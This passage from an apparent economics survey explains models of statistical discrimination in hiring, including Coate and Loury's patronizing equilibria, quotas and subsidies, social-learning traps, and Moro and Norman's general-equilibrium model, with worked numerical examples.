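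In the worked example, suppose white workers are in the high equilibrium and black workers, a small minority, are in the low one. Employers hire 65% of white applicants, and a government quota now requires them to hire 65% of black applicants too. They still believe that only 20% of black workers have trained, so they meet the quota by lowering the cutoff for black applicants from 0.8 to about 0.24. At that cutoff, a trained worker has a 94% chance of being hired and an untrained worker has a 57% chance. The incentive to train is therefore 0.37, and workers whose training cost is 0.4 still don't train. Employers' low opinion of black workers remains correct, and they would return to the 0.8 cutoff if the government lifted the quota.

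Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The quota would also be met if employers used a cutoff of 0.4 for everyone and 60% of both groups trained, but in the example, employers who start with a low opinion of black workers never reach that outcome.

A quota can even reduce the share of black workers who train. Coate and Loury describe a test that only trained workers can pass and only untrained workers can fail, though workers of either kind can get an unclear result. If more than half of white workers train and black workers are few enough, the only stable outcome under the quota is that the share of black workers who train equals the share of white workers who don't. For example, if 70% of white workers train, only 30% of black workers will, even if 40% did before the quota.

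Black workers in the worked example are nevertheless much better off under the quota, because they get more jobs at the same pay. Employers lose 0.27 on each black applicant. The danger in the model is that the quota may have to be permanent and may confirm employers' low opinion of black workers. Fang and Moro regard the fixed wages as a weakness of the model, since a quota changes how profitable it is to hire each group. They describe later work in which wages adjust and a quota can leave the workers it is meant to help worse off.

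The size of the quota also matters in this example. If the government required employers to hire 50% of black applicants instead of 65%, employers would set the black cutoff at 0.36. The incentive would be 0.46, so 60% of black workers would train, and employers would then choose to hire 65% of black applicants. Any initial target between about 16% and 60% would work. Fang and Moro report a similar finding from another paper by Coate and Loury. In that paper's model, employers are prejudiced as well as pessimistic, and targets that rise gradually are more likely to end the disparity than a requirement of immediate parity.

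Coate and Loury give two conditions, either of which should be enough for a quota to remove the stereotype. One is that scores give little information about who has trained. The other is that training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest. They do not claim that quotas usually fail.

There are other reasons to doubt that patronizing equilibria are common. Craig and Fryer (2017), in *Complementary Bias*, cite Joseph Altonji and Rebecca Blank's result that these equilibria vanish if workers can choose how much to train instead of only whether to train. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily produced the good outcome in the laboratory but not the patronizing one. Their participants trained more than the theory predicted because of a certainty effect, the extra weight people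 give to a certain outcome. In the test with three results, a trained worker under the quota is certain to get the job.

### Paying workers instead of employers

Coate and Loury prefer to reward workers from the disfavoured group for getting good jobs. In the worked example, a bonus of 0.25 for each black worker who gets the job would raise the incentive at the strict cutoff from 0.32 to 0.40. The middle workers would then train, and employers would notice and lower the cutoff to 0.4. The incentive there would be 0.48 even without the bonus, so the government could phase the bonus out.

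Paying employers is riskier. A subsidy of 0.3 for each black worker hired would at first lower the cutoff to 0.68, enough to make the middle workers train. But once employers saw that 60% had trained, they would lower the cutoff to 0.26, since the subsidy covers part of their loss on a bad hire. The incentive to train would then drop to 0.39, and the middle workers would stop training. A subsidy of 0.25 would avoid this, but a government is unlikely to know workers' costs well enough to tell which subsidy would work.

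A bonus for workers can fail too. If employers hire nobody from the group, no worker expects to collect the bonus, however large it is. Coate and Loury concede that a quota may then be the only way to make progress.

Craig and Fryer propose another remedy, called investment insurance. The government sees a less accurate version of the employer's information and offers to hire any worker the employer rejects who appears to have trained. This gives workers more reason to train without giving employers a reason to lower their standards. Craig and Fryer find that a version of this policy does better than affirmative action in models like Coate and Loury's. The policy requires a government that can judge applicants and is willing to employ them.

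### When employers must invest too

Workers also form expectations about employers. In Craig and Fryer's model, a firm can invest in making itself a good place for a particular group to work, for example by offering flexible hours. Workers can't see directly whether it has done so, just as the firm can't see whether they have trained. They use a noisy signal about the firm to decide whether to apply, and the firm decides whom to hire. Each side invests only if it expects enough of the other side to have invested.

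One of their numerical examples has three equilibria, in which all, one-third or none of the firms and workers invest. The one-third equilibrium is a tipping point. If 30% of firms and workers invest, the returns justify investment by less than 28% of them, and both shares keep falling to zero.

Workers' pessimism can keep a group in the bad equilibrium even if employers begin with an open mind. Craig and Fryer imagine that employers stopped discriminating and thought equally well of both races as soon as Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If black workers still expected hostility, after generations of it, they would not train. Employers would then see few trained black applicants and lower their opinion of the group. A small group has an extra disadvantage because a firm that pays a fixed cost to accommodate it gets fewer workers in return.

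Remedies aimed at only firms or only workers do badly here. A quota may make firms less willing to invest, and can even lead the minority to stop investing. In their revised paper, Craig and Fryer (2018) make this criticism of any policy that does not address both sides of the coordination problem. They propose insuring both firms' and workers' investments.

As evidence, Craig and Fryer point to Year Up and Per Scholas, two American job training programmes that also connect trainees with interested employers. In randomized trials, trainees earned about 30% more than the control group, while 207 other programmes raised monthly earnings by an average of 9.3%. Craig and Fryer call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak, because two unusually successful programmes may differ from the rest in many other ways.

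### When employers choose how closely to look

Employers in Coate and Loury's model get workers' scores without effort. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, Echenique and Li (2022) model an employer who must spend attention to get information and can decide what to find out. He will promote one of two workers, Michael and Wendy, who have the same abilities and can each choose whether to work hard.

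Suppose the employer expects only Michael to work hard. Michael is then the safer choice, so the employer saves attention by promoting him unless Wendy is clearly better. In a numerical example, Michael is promoted 98% of the time when he is more productive, 74% of the time when they are equal and 9% of the time when she is more productive. Extra effort therefore improves Wendy's chances less than his. If the effort required is enough to deter her but not him, he works hard and she doesn't, as the employer expected.

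This equilibrium exists only if assessing the workers is neither very easy nor very difficult for the employer. When it is easy, he compares them carefully and both work hard. When it is more difficult, his impartial judgments become so unreliable that neither works hard. He may then earn more by favouring Michael, since one worker makes an effort and there is less to check. The employer and Michael prefer this to impartiality but Wendy does not, so neither equilibrium is Pareto-worse than the other. The discrimination therefore reflects a conflict of interests instead of a coordination failure, and it can't be a prisoner's dilemma among employers because the model has only one employer.

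Echenique and Li find that a rule giving both workers an equal chance of promotion removes the discriminatory equilibrium without creating a patronizing one. But when attention takes a lot of effort, neither worker works hard in the equilibrium that remains. They also find that making attention easier, which anti-bias training tries to do by getting managers to slow down, can increase discrimination as well as reduce it.

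The result depends on the two workers competing for one promotion. If the employer dealt with each separately, as in Coate and Loury's model, discriminating between identical workers would not generally maximize its profit.

### Why a bad reputation lasts

Kim and Loury (2018), in *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, argue that a stereotype may persist even if everyone becomes more optimistic, contrary to the impression Coate and Loury's model could give. In their model, workers retire and newcomers replace them. Each newcomer decides once whether to train, but employers can't tell workers' ages, so they judge him partly by what earlier generations did. Employers give applicants with unclear test results the benefit of the doubt only when a large enough share of the whole group has trained.

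Suppose that share is 40% and the group starts at 20%. Each year 2.5% of workers retire, and workers discount the future at 3% a year. Training costs are the same as in the worked example. Over a career, training is worth 0.32 if employers are always strict and 0.48 if they always give the benefit of the doubt.

Even if every newcomer with a cost of 0.4 trained from now on, the group would take about 28 years to reach 40%. A newcomer certain of this would still value training at only 0.35, because most of the benefit would come late in his career or after it, so nobody in his position trains. If the group started at 35%, the wait would be nine years and training would be worth 0.42. Newcomers could then train if they expected others to, although pessimistic expectations would still bring the share down to 20%. With these numbers, a group that starts below about 33% is in what Kim and Loury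 call a reputation trap, and no change of expectations will get it out.

Employers could end the wait by lowering the cutoff early, but they would lose money in the meantime, and each would prefer that the others did it. This can be a prisoner's dilemma, as it is in the worked example if workers train only after they have seen employers lower the cutoff. If all employers lower it immediately, each loses 0.12 per applicant on the first cohort of workers and makes 0.36 on the second, for a total of 0.24. If none does, each makes 0.04 on both cohorts, or 0.08 in total. An employer who waits while the others go first makes 0.04 and then 0.36, or 0.40. One who goes first alone loses 0.12, then returns to the strict cutoff and makes 0.04, for a total loss of 0.08.

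Each employer does better by waiting, whatever the others do (0.40 against 0.24, and 0.08 against −0.08), yet all of them do worse if they all wait than if none does. The problem would disappear if workers trusted an announcement of the lower cutoff, since employers could then keep the strict cutoff until the first newly trained applicants arrived. It is also temporary, because every employer prefers the lower cutoff once the second cohort has trained.

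## Models in which employers share the benefits of fair hiring but not its costs

An employer who lowers his standard before a group's workers have trained pays for a better workforce that his rivals can also hire from. Rivals might also benefit from information about the group or from a better pool of job seekers. These shared benefits can put employers in a true prisoner's dilemma, but only if enough of the benefit reaches other employers, which doesn't happen in several of the models below.

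### The condition for any number of employers

Suppose a market has *n* employers. Judging a group's applicants individually costs an employer *c* and brings a benefit of *b* to every employer, including the one who pays. If *k* other employers judge individually, he gets *b*(*k* + 1) − *c* by doing the same and *bk* by excluding the group. Excluding is therefore better by *c* − *b*, whatever the others do. If all *n* judge individually, each gets *nb* − *c*, and if none does, each gets 0. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

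*b* < *c* < *nb*

The table shows one employer's payoff in a market of ten, where *b* is 1 and *c* is 3.

| Other employers who judge individually | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He judges individually | −2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| He excludes | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In a model with ten employers, an employer always gains 2 by excluding a group instead of judging applicants individually. Yet each employer gets 7 if all ten judge individually and 0 if all ten exclude. As few as four employers could gain by signing a binding agreement to judge individually. They would get 1 each, while the other six would get 4 each.

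Adding employers makes a dilemma more likely if they divide a fixed benefit. Suppose one employer's careful hiring costs it 3 and is worth 10 to employers as a whole, split equally. With three employers, each would get 3.33, so any of them would pay the cost. With four, each would get 2.50 and wouldn't. If employers instead benefit in proportion to how much hiring they do, a firm that does more than 30% of the hiring would pay the cost even if no other firm did.

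The condition includes only the benefits that employers receive. If competition for the group's workers turns 8 of the 10 into higher wages, employers have 2 left to share, which is less than the cost of 3. Fair hiring would still benefit the town, but employers would be better off without it.

A free rider must also be able to collect the benefit. An employer who rejects everyone from a group gains nothing from learning how good the group's workers are. To free ride, he must reject the group's untried applicants and then hire those who have proved themselves elsewhere. This behavior fits a demand for experience better than it fits the job advertisements of 1960, which ruled out whole races.

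### What a trial hire teaches other employers

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a series of firms that hire one worker each. A firm can see a candidate's group and characteristics, such as a test score or a reference letter, but not the candidate's skill. It predicts skill from the records of everyone whom earlier firms hired. The groups are identical, but firms suspect that the same score or letter indicates different levels of skill in different groups, so they estimate a separate formula for each group.

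If the first few minority hires happen to turn out badly, the formula for the minority will be too pessimistic. Firms may then hire only from the majority, so they collect no new data on the minority and never correct the formula. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation.

Whether firms correct a mistaken belief about minority candidates depends on how many majority candidates they see. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and measure skill perfectly, but firms have wrongly learned to count a minority candidate's score at half its value. They then treat a minority candidate who scores 90 as if he had scored 45. If he has one majority rival, there is a 45% chance that the rival scores below 45 and the firm hires the minority candidate and learns from doing so. If he has ten rivals, the chance that all of them score below 45 is about one in 3,000.

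Komiyama and Noda prove more generally that the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero as the records accumulate if each vacancy has one candidate from each group. They also prove that if each vacancy has one minority candidate and many majority candidates, firms may never hire from the minority after the initial sample. The chance of this falls only very slowly as the number of firms grows. In a market of a thousand firms, ten majority candidates per vacancy are enough for the proof.

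Each firm does better by hiring the candidate who looks best, whatever other firms do, because a trial hire would help only the firms that came later. But this isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, because the first firm hires only once and so could never recover what it lost by experimenting. A rule requiring early firms to experiment would have every firm's support only if they voted before knowing their place in the queue. If the same ten employers hired repeatedly, each would benefit from the others' experiments, and the model would come close to the ten-employer example.

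Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, employers could still be worse off if they all cooperated than if none did, because they rarely learn ten times as much from ten trial hires as from one. In the extreme case, all ten employers learn everything from a single trial. Each then gets 1 − 3 = −2 if all ten make a trial hire and 0 if none does. They would do best to share the cost of one trial, at 0.30 each, although each would rather let the other nine pay.

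A temporary subsidy can work here because information lasts, whereas in the earlier two-employer dilemma the government had to subsidize fair hiring forever. Komiyama and Noda propose paying the difference between a firm's best estimate of a candidate's skill and the most optimistic estimate that is reasonable given the data. The payment is large for a group that firms know little about and shrinks as they hire from it. In one version the government stops paying once it has enough data, and the total cost then hardly grows with the number of firms.

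They also examine the Rooney Rule, which requires firms to interview at least one minority candidate and is named after a National Football League policy. The rule can end perpetual underestimation if interviews are informative enough. But when there are many majority candidates, the second-best of them is often better than the best minority candidate, and the rule keeps that person from being interviewed. In their simulations, firms avoided most of this problem by dropping the rule after 100 hires.

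### When employers keep what they learn to themselves

Komiyama and Noda assume that firms share all their hiring records. Firms may have good reason not to, since an employer that discovers a group is better than its reputation can hire workers from that group cheaply until its rivals find out.

Lepage (2020), in *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market*, models employers who learn only from their own hires. They know how productive group A is and start with an estimate for group B that is right on average but uncertain. Suppose workers in both groups produce 100 on average, and an employer gives his initial estimate the same weight as one hire. If his first hire from group B produces 120, his estimate rises to 110. He hires more of the group's workers, and after nine more who each produce 100, his estimate is down to about 102. If his first hire produces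 80, his estimate falls to 90. He may then stop hiring from the group and never find out that his estimate is too low.

So only the pessimistic mistakes last. Group B's wage depends on the most pessimistic employer its workers still need, just as the wage in Becker's town depended on the most prejudiced one. Lepage finds that this wage settles below their productivity. In the long run, the share of employers who underrate group B equals group A's share of the workforce. For example, if three-quarters of workers belong to group A, three-quarters of employers underrate group B.

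An employer who wrongly gives up on group B bears the cost himself, and his rivals gain because they can hire group B workers for less, so this is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a coordination failure. Competition may still not correct the mistake. Employers who underrate group B are more likely to fail, but their replacements can also have bad luck with their first hires. In Lepage's simulations, a wage gap remained even when such employers were twice as likely as others to leave the market, although he accepts that extremely high turnover could remove it.

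Employers can free ride once they can see how other employers' hires turn out. Lepage points out that this information can correct mistakes but also gives each employer less reason to hire from group B himself. The same problem arises in bandit games, in which players choose between an option they know and one they don't. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), players stop experimenting at the same level of pessimism however many of them there are. Applied to hiring, this means that ten employers who shared their results would give up on a group as early as one would, although the information would be worth far more to the ten together. A sufficiently hopeful employer would still experiment for his own benefit, so this is free riding but not a strict prisoner's dilemma.

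Keeping results private may encourage employers to experiment with whom they hire. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) examines players who see one another's choices but not the results, and finds that they experiment more than they would if the results were public. One reason is that a player may experiment to convince a rival that the experiment is going well, hoping the rival will experiment too. Employers are often in a similar position, because they can see whom a competitor hires more easily than how those people perform.

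Large employers also have less reason to wait for others. Lepage expects them to learn faster, since they make more hires and can use what they learn in more future hires. But small firms may still set the wage, and he estimates that about 17% of black workers in the United States worked at firms with fewer than 25 workers in 1998. A large company can behave like many small ones if each manager hires separately. Benson and Lepage (2025) found that managers who had bad early experiences with black workers hired fewer of them for a long time.

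### Learning about one worker at a time

A group can also fall behind even if no one has mistaken beliefs about it. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) begins with one employer, one job and two workers. Worker A is very slightly more likely than worker B to be good at the job, so the employer tries A first.

What happens next depends on the job. In sales or research, occasional successes show who the good workers are. If A has no success, the employer soon rates him no higher than B and from then on treats them equally. In piloting or routine surgery, bad workers are identified by occasional failures. Each day without a failure improves the employer's opinion of A, and B gets a chance only if A fails.

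For jobs that reveal failures, Bardhi and colleagues calculate B's expected lifetime earnings as a share of A's when the two are almost identical:

(1 − *p*) × *λ* / (*λ* + *r*)

Here *p* is the probability that A is good, *λ* is the rate at which a bad worker's failures occur and *r* is the rate at which workers discount the future. B can expect 38% of what A earns if *p* is 60%, the discount rate is 5% and a bad worker fails once a year on average. Even if a bad worker failed immediately, B would get only 40%, because there is a 60% chance that A is good and keeps the job.

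The employer loses nothing by this and A gains what B loses, so it isn't a dilemma or a coordination failure. If the employer couldn't see the workers' groups, the workers would have equal prospects and he would be only slightly worse off. Onuchic contrasts this with learning traps that waste talent, such as Komiyama and Noda's. In another of her examples, a model by Che, Kim and Zhong, buyers choose sellers by their ratings. If buyers avoid sellers from one group, the platform collects little data on them, so even their good ratings carry little information and buyers have reason to keep avoiding them. That looks more like a coordination failure, because the ratings would be worth acting on if other buyers acted on them.

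Workers might escape such traps by offering to work for less at first. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), a study of drivers on an online platform, estimates that minority drivers start out charging 7.2% less than they do once established, compared with 4.7% less for other drivers. If an applicant in the ten-employer example accepted a wage cut of more than 2 during his trial, the employer's cost would fall below 1 and the dilemma would disappear.

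Applicants can only partly solve this problem by offering to work for less. An applicant may accept a lower wage to build his own reputation, but he has no reason to accept one for what employers learn about the rest of his group. He also needs savings, and the law must allow a wage that low. When jobs are scarce, workers from the favoured group can make the same offer. Bardhi and colleagues find that in a large market, the disfavoured group waits just as long for its chance even if workers can pay employers to hire them.

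### The pool of job seekers

Hiring decisions also affect who is still looking for work. *Statistical discrimination from composition effects in the market for low-skilled workers* (Masters, 2013) models two racial groups in which 90.5% of workers are highly productive. Firms interview applicants, and 92% of interviews reveal whether the applicant is highly productive. After an inconclusive interview, a firm relies on what it knows about the unemployed members of the applicant's group.

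Suppose firms hire white applicants after inconclusive interviews but reject black applicants. Some unproductive white workers get jobs and leave the pool of unemployed workers, while all unproductive black workers stay in it. Masters chose the model's values to match unemployment among Americans without a high school diploma. With those values, 53% of unemployed white workers are highly productive but only 29% of unemployed black workers are. His figures imply that hiring from a group after an inconclusive interview is profitable if at least 31% of its unemployed workers are highly productive, so firms have reason to keep treating the two groups differently. Unemployment is 6.9% for white workers and 13.4% for black workers.

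An employer who hires an unproductive worker by mistake helps his rivals, because they can no longer make the same mistake with that worker. He bears the cost and they share the benefit, but the result is a coordination failure rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If only one firm starts hiring black applicants after inconclusive interviews, it loses about 7% of the cost of hiring each one. If all firms do it, 52% of the unemployed in both groups are highly productive, and each hire after an inconclusive interview earns a profit of about 65% of the hiring cost. No firm would then want to stop. Unemployment would be 6.3% for both groups.

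Masters calculates that if employers couldn't see an applicant's race, the market would reach this better equilibrium in a little over two years. White unemployment would rise at first, but by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The gain in total welfare is small, and it isn't clear who would campaign for it, because workers in the model earn no more than their time is worth to them outside the job, and new firms enter until an unfilled vacancy is worth nothing.

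The model also assumes that employers know nothing about an applicant's work history. If they could tell how long he had been looking for a job, they would have less need to judge him by his group. Masters defends the assumption for low-skilled workers, who often move in and out of the labour force.

Masters does find a true prisoner's dilemma, but it is over interviewing. If firms must invest in advance to interview well, each gains by investing, although all of them would be better off if none did. A firm that spots an unproductive applicant leaves him for other firms to deal with, which makes interviewing more valuable to them too. In the model, unemployment would be 2.1% with no interviews and 14.3% with perfect ones. Judging applicants carefully is therefore the selfish choice here, whereas it was the cooperative one in the ten-employer example. That example assumed that giving a group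 a chance and examining its applicants closely go together, and that both help other employers. In Masters's model, giving the group a chance helps other employers, but examining its applicants closely harms them.

Firing can also affect the pool of job seekers. Cavounidis and Lang, in *Discrimination and Worker Evaluation*, model employers who monitor black workers and fire those who seem to perform badly, but keep white workers without monitoring them. The fired workers lower the average productivity of black job seekers, which gives the next employer a reason to monitor. This can continue even if black workers as a whole are more productive than white workers. As in Masters's model, the same market can settle into either of two patterns, here monitoring or not monitoring, so the problem is closer to a coordination failure than to a prisoner's dilemma.

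### Skills that workers can take elsewhere

When many employers hire fairly, a group's workers also have more reason to train. In Coate and Loury's model, this effect led to a coordination failure. Masters describes a related model by Mailath, Samuelson and Shaked, in which firms can see an applicant's skill but must decide which group to search in. If they all search in one group, its members have more reason to acquire skills, and each firm then has a reason to keep searching there. This is also a coordination problem, because a firm would be willing to search in the other group if enough of that group's members were skilled.

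Discrimination in hiring is a prisoner's dilemma only if fair hiring remains unprofitable for the individual employer even after the excluded group has responded. On-the-job training could keep it unprofitable. Suppose an employer spends 3 to train a beginner from that group, and the skill adds 10 to what the worker produces over his career. He changes jobs so often that ten employers each get a tenth of that career. If his pay stays the same, each employer gains 1 from the skill, as in the table for ten employers. An employer then does best by refusing beginners and hiring people whom others have trained.

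But the worker's pay will probably rise, because ten employers are competing for a skill they can all use. If it rises by the full 10, employers gain nothing, and the worker has good reason to pay for the training by accepting a lower starting wage. Becker made this argument about general training in his later work on human capital. If pay rises by 5, employers share the other 5, or 0.50 each. This is still a dilemma, since the training costs 3, which is more than one employer gains but less than they all gain together. Yet the worker also gains 5, so he would pay for the training if he could.

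With these numbers, employers face a dilemma only if pay rises by less than 7 and workers don't cover the cost themselves. Workers wouldn't want to cover it if their pay rose by less than 3. If their pay rose by between 3 and 7, they would want to, but they might have no savings, or a minimum wage might rule out a low-paid apprenticeship. People whom employers have long kept out of good jobs are presumably the least likely to have savings.

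## Models in which exclusion benefits one group or raises output

Fair hiring benefited all ten employers in the earlier example only because the invented numbers made it worth more than it cost. In other models, fair hiring lowers total output or leaves some workers worse off than exclusion does.

### Pay that follows the group average

Phelps's 1972 model is the simplest case. As before, the employer gives an applicant's test score the weight *w* = V / (V + E) and the group's mean the remaining weight. V is the variance of ability, and E is the variance of the test's error. Competition forces employers to pay each worker what they expect him to produce. If *w* is one half and two equally large groups have means of 60 and 50, their members earn 60 and 50 on average. If the law forbids employers to use group means, and they use the overall mean of 55 for everyone with the same weight, average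 pay becomes 57.5 in the first group and 52.5 in the second.

Fang and Moro point out that such a ban redistributes wages without changing total output. Everyone does the same job with the same ability, so workers still produce 55 on average. The first group loses what the second gains, so neither rule is Pareto-worse than the other. Employers neither gain nor lose because their wage bill stays the same.

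In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) took the view Donohue attributes to economists and didn't count this as discrimination. If the second group's mean is lower because of worse schools, they would blame discrimination in schooling, not in the labour market. They accepted that a worker from the second group still earns less on average than an equally able one from the first.

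Aigner and Cain also examined groups with equal means but a less reliable test for one of them. High scorers in that group then earn less than high scorers in the other, low scorers earn more, and average pay is equal. The group loses on average only if employers dislike uncertainty and pay less because of it. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain the actual gap between black and white workers with the same schooling, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30%. They argued that large firms can absorb the risk of a few bad hires, that employers more willing to take risks would bid up the underpaid group's wages, and that a discount that large would create a market for better tests.

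### Workers in the wrong job

Output does change if there are two jobs. In Fang and Moro's example, only people below a certain ability are productive in the lower job, and only people above it are productive in the upper job. Suppose the dividing line is 55. An employer who uses group means assigns members of the first group to the upper job if they score at least 50, and members of the second if they score at least 60, because his estimate of their ability reaches 55 at those scores. If he is banned from using group means, he uses a cutoff of 55 for everyone. A member of the first group who scores 52 then goes to the lower job, although the employer's best estimate of his ability would have been 56.

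If ability and test error both have a standard deviation of 10, the ban on using group averages raises the share of workers in the wrong job from 21% to 23%, so using the averages raises output slightly. But it also makes errors against capable workers more unequal. Among people able to do the upper job, employers who use group averages wrongly assign 46% of the second group to the lower job, compared with 10% of the first group. Under the ban, they wrongly assign 29% of the second group and 21% of the first.

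### Who trains, and at what cost

Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz (1983) let workers raise their own productivity. In their model, as Fang and Moro restate it, each unit of training adds *b* to what a worker produces, and *X* units cost him *cX*²/2. The groups start out with the same abilities, but employers have a less reliable test for one of them. An employer gives a score only the weight *w*, so another unit of training raises pay by *wb* on average instead of *b*. Workers therefore stop training at

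*X* = (*b*/*c*) × V / (V + E)

and the group with the less reliable test trains less.

Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 1. The test is perfect for the first group, while for the second its error variance is half the variance of ability, so the weights are 1 and two-thirds. Workers in the first group train for 10 units and those in the second for 6.67. The last unit of training costs a worker 10 in the first group and 6.67 in the second, but it adds 10 to output in both. Society would therefore gain by shifting some training from the first group to the second, where an additional unit costs less.

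A ban on using group membership does this. If the groups are the same size, the best single weight for all scores is 0.8, and everyone does 8 units of training. Total training falls slightly, but its average value after costs rises from 47.2 to 48.

With less reliable tests, the same ban can do harm. If the two weights start at 0.8 and 0.4, the best single weight is 0.53, and the average value of training after costs drops from 40 to 39.1. The first group trains much less, and the second group's extra training doesn't make up for it. Lundberg and Startz warned against generalizing from their result. They meant it to show that when employers have incomplete information, letting them use more of it doesn't necessarily make society better off.

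Stewart Schwab (1986) found an effect that can go either way even if nobody trains. Some workers in his model take standardized jobs, where the employer can't tell individuals apart and pays everyone the average product of those who join. The rest work for themselves and earn according to their ability. The wage *W* in the standardized jobs must satisfy

*W* = average product of everyone who earns no more than *W* alone

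The most able person in such a job produces more than the wage, since everyone else lowers the average. Slightly more able people would also produce more in the job than alone, but the wage is too low to attract them, so too few people take these jobs.

Suppose self-employed people produce 80% of what they would in a standardized job, and firms pay a wage equal to the average output of the workers they hire. Half of group A would produce 20 in the job and half would produce 40. If all of them joined, the wage would be 30, but the more productive half can earn 32 working for themselves, so they stay out. In group B, half would produce 40 and half would produce 44, so the wage is 42 and everyone joins.

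If a ban makes firms pay both groups the same, the wage is 36 and everyone joins, including the abler half of group A, who each produce 8 more than before. But if the abler half of group B would each produce 60 instead of 44, they leave when the ban lowers their wage, because they can earn 48 alone. Each then produces 12 less, which outweighs the gain of 8 in group A. Whether the ban raises output depends on how abilities are spread within each group, which a lawmaker is unlikely to know.

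### When skilled and unskilled work depend on each other

Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, start from identical groups, as Coate and Loury did, but in their model the groups' interests conflict. Moro and Norman thought that models that treat the groups separately, like Coate and Loury's, made Jim Crow laws and apartheid hard to explain, because those systems would have been pointless if the people they protected had gained nothing from them.

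Output in their model requires a complex task, which only trained workers can do, and a simple task, which anyone can do. The tasks complement each other, meaning that a worker in one is worth more when the other has more workers. Employers see an applicant's group and test result but not whether he has trained.

If more white workers train, complex work becomes more plentiful and the value of one more trained worker falls. Simple work becomes relatively scarce, so its wage rises. Both changes give black and white workers less reason to train, but white workers also experience an offsetting effect. Employers trust a white applicant's good test result more when more white workers have trained, so they pay more for it.

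In Moro and Norman's main example, the groups are equally large and output is the square root of C × S, where C is the amount of complex work and S the amount of simple work. A trained worker gets a high test result two-thirds of the time and an untrained worker one-third of the time. Workers' training costs are spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.18, so a tenth of workers would train even if it didn't raise their wages.

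| | Everyone, if employers ignore group | Favoured group, under exclusion | Excluded group, under exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who train | 27% | 55% | 10% |
| Wage after a high result | 0.380 | 0.576 | 0.307 |
| Wage after a low result | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Expected wage of a trained worker | 0.346 | 0.487 | 0.307 |
| Expected wage of an untrained worker | 0.313 | 0.397 | 0.307 |

Everyone in the favoured group does better under exclusion and everyone in the excluded group does worse. Wages in the model add up to total output, and by these figures output is about 17% higher under exclusion. This is partly because more people train overall (32% rather than 27%) and partly because group membership helps employers assign trained people to the complex task.

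The excluded group in this model can't recover by changing its own expectations, so its exclusion isn't a coordination failure. As long as 55% of the favoured group train, only the tenth of the excluded group who enjoy training have any reason to train. Equal treatment would require the favoured group to train less and earn less, which Moro and Norman use to explain both that group's resistance to it and the case for reverse discrimination. Firms compete until they make no profit, with or without exclusion, so exclusion isn't a dilemma among employers.

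Moro and Norman prove that concentrating a fixed number of trained workers in one group raises output but also raises the cost of training, because some people with low training costs no longer train and others with higher costs do. The proof can't be used to rank the outcomes with and without exclusion, since they usually have different numbers of trained workers, and Moro and Norman don't conclude that exclusion generally raises output after costs.

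Both groups can even gain from exclusion. If the cost of training runs from 0.03 to 0.23 instead, nobody trains under equal treatment and the economy produces nothing. Under exclusion, 39% of the favoured group train and excluded workers earn about 0.25, so equal treatment is Pareto-worse. The case is artificial because few economies would produce nothing without trained workers, but Moro and Norman report that less extreme examples exist.

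Exclusion may need legal backing if the favoured group is small. With the numbers in the table, if that group is less than about 21% of workers, people who can do complex work are so scarce that employers would give excluded workers a chance at it even though they are unlikely to have trained. Those workers would then have a reason to train, and exclusion would end. Yet a small group gains the most per head from keeping the complex task to itself. Moro and Norman suggest this is why a ruling minority needs legislation like apartheid's.

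In *A theory of discriminatory institutions, with applications to apartheid* (Choy, 2024), workers in the dominant group benefit from the oppressed group's labour when it complements their own, but the two groups also compete for other inputs, such as land or capital. Depending on which effect is larger, dominant workers may gain most from a free labour market, forced discrimination or the complete removal of the other group.

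### Equally skilled workers in dead-end jobs

In Moro and Norman's model, the excluded workers are less skilled. That prediction fits poorly for women in countries where they now get more education than men. In Gu and Norman's *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020), the groups are equally skilled but can differ in which jobs they accept.

High-tech firms in this model pay well but want only qualified workers, whom they can't identify with certainty. Low-tech firms hire anyone. A qualified worker who meets a low-tech firm first must decide whether to take the job or keep looking. Suppose 50 qualified and 50 unqualified women are looking for work, and half of the qualified ones settle for low-tech jobs. Then only 25 of the 75 women still looking are qualified. High-tech firms therefore demand a better interview from women than from men, which makes it sensible for a qualified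 woman to take the low-tech job.

Members of a group can free ride on one another, because a qualified woman who holds out for a better job improves employers' opinion of every other woman still looking but bears the burden of waiting alone. As in Moro and Norman's model, one group's choices affect the other's incentives, so unequal treatment can arise even if the market would have only one equilibrium without groups. Equal treatment can also be unstable. In some cases a tiny difference in the share of qualified workers leads men to refuse all low-tech jobs or women to accept all of them.

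Gu and Norman find that a quota works well in their model, unlike in Coate and Loury's. If firms must hire men and women in proportion to their numbers, they have to lower the standard for women whenever women looking for work are less likely than men to be qualified. Qualified women then have a better chance than qualified men of getting a high-tech job, so they stop accepting worse jobs, and the unequal equilibria disappear. The quota doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to acquire skills, but only because the model fixes skill from the start. Wages are fixed too, although Gu and Norman see no reason why flexible wages would change the result.

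### A planner who trains only one group

A market might reach an unequal outcome that a well-meaning government would never choose, so Norman (2003), in *Statistical Discrimination and Efficiency*, asked how a planner with no better information than employers would maximize total welfare. Treating the groups differently puts fewer workers in the wrong job, but it may make training more expensive.

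Fang and Moro illustrate the argument with an economy where output is again the square root of C × S. Training costs nothing for half of each group and 0.1 for everyone else. Test results are as reliable as in Moro and Norman's example.

| | Complex work | Simple work | Output | Training cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with no cost train | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.408 | 0 | 0.408 |
| Everyone trains | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
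| One whole group trains, the other doesn't | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

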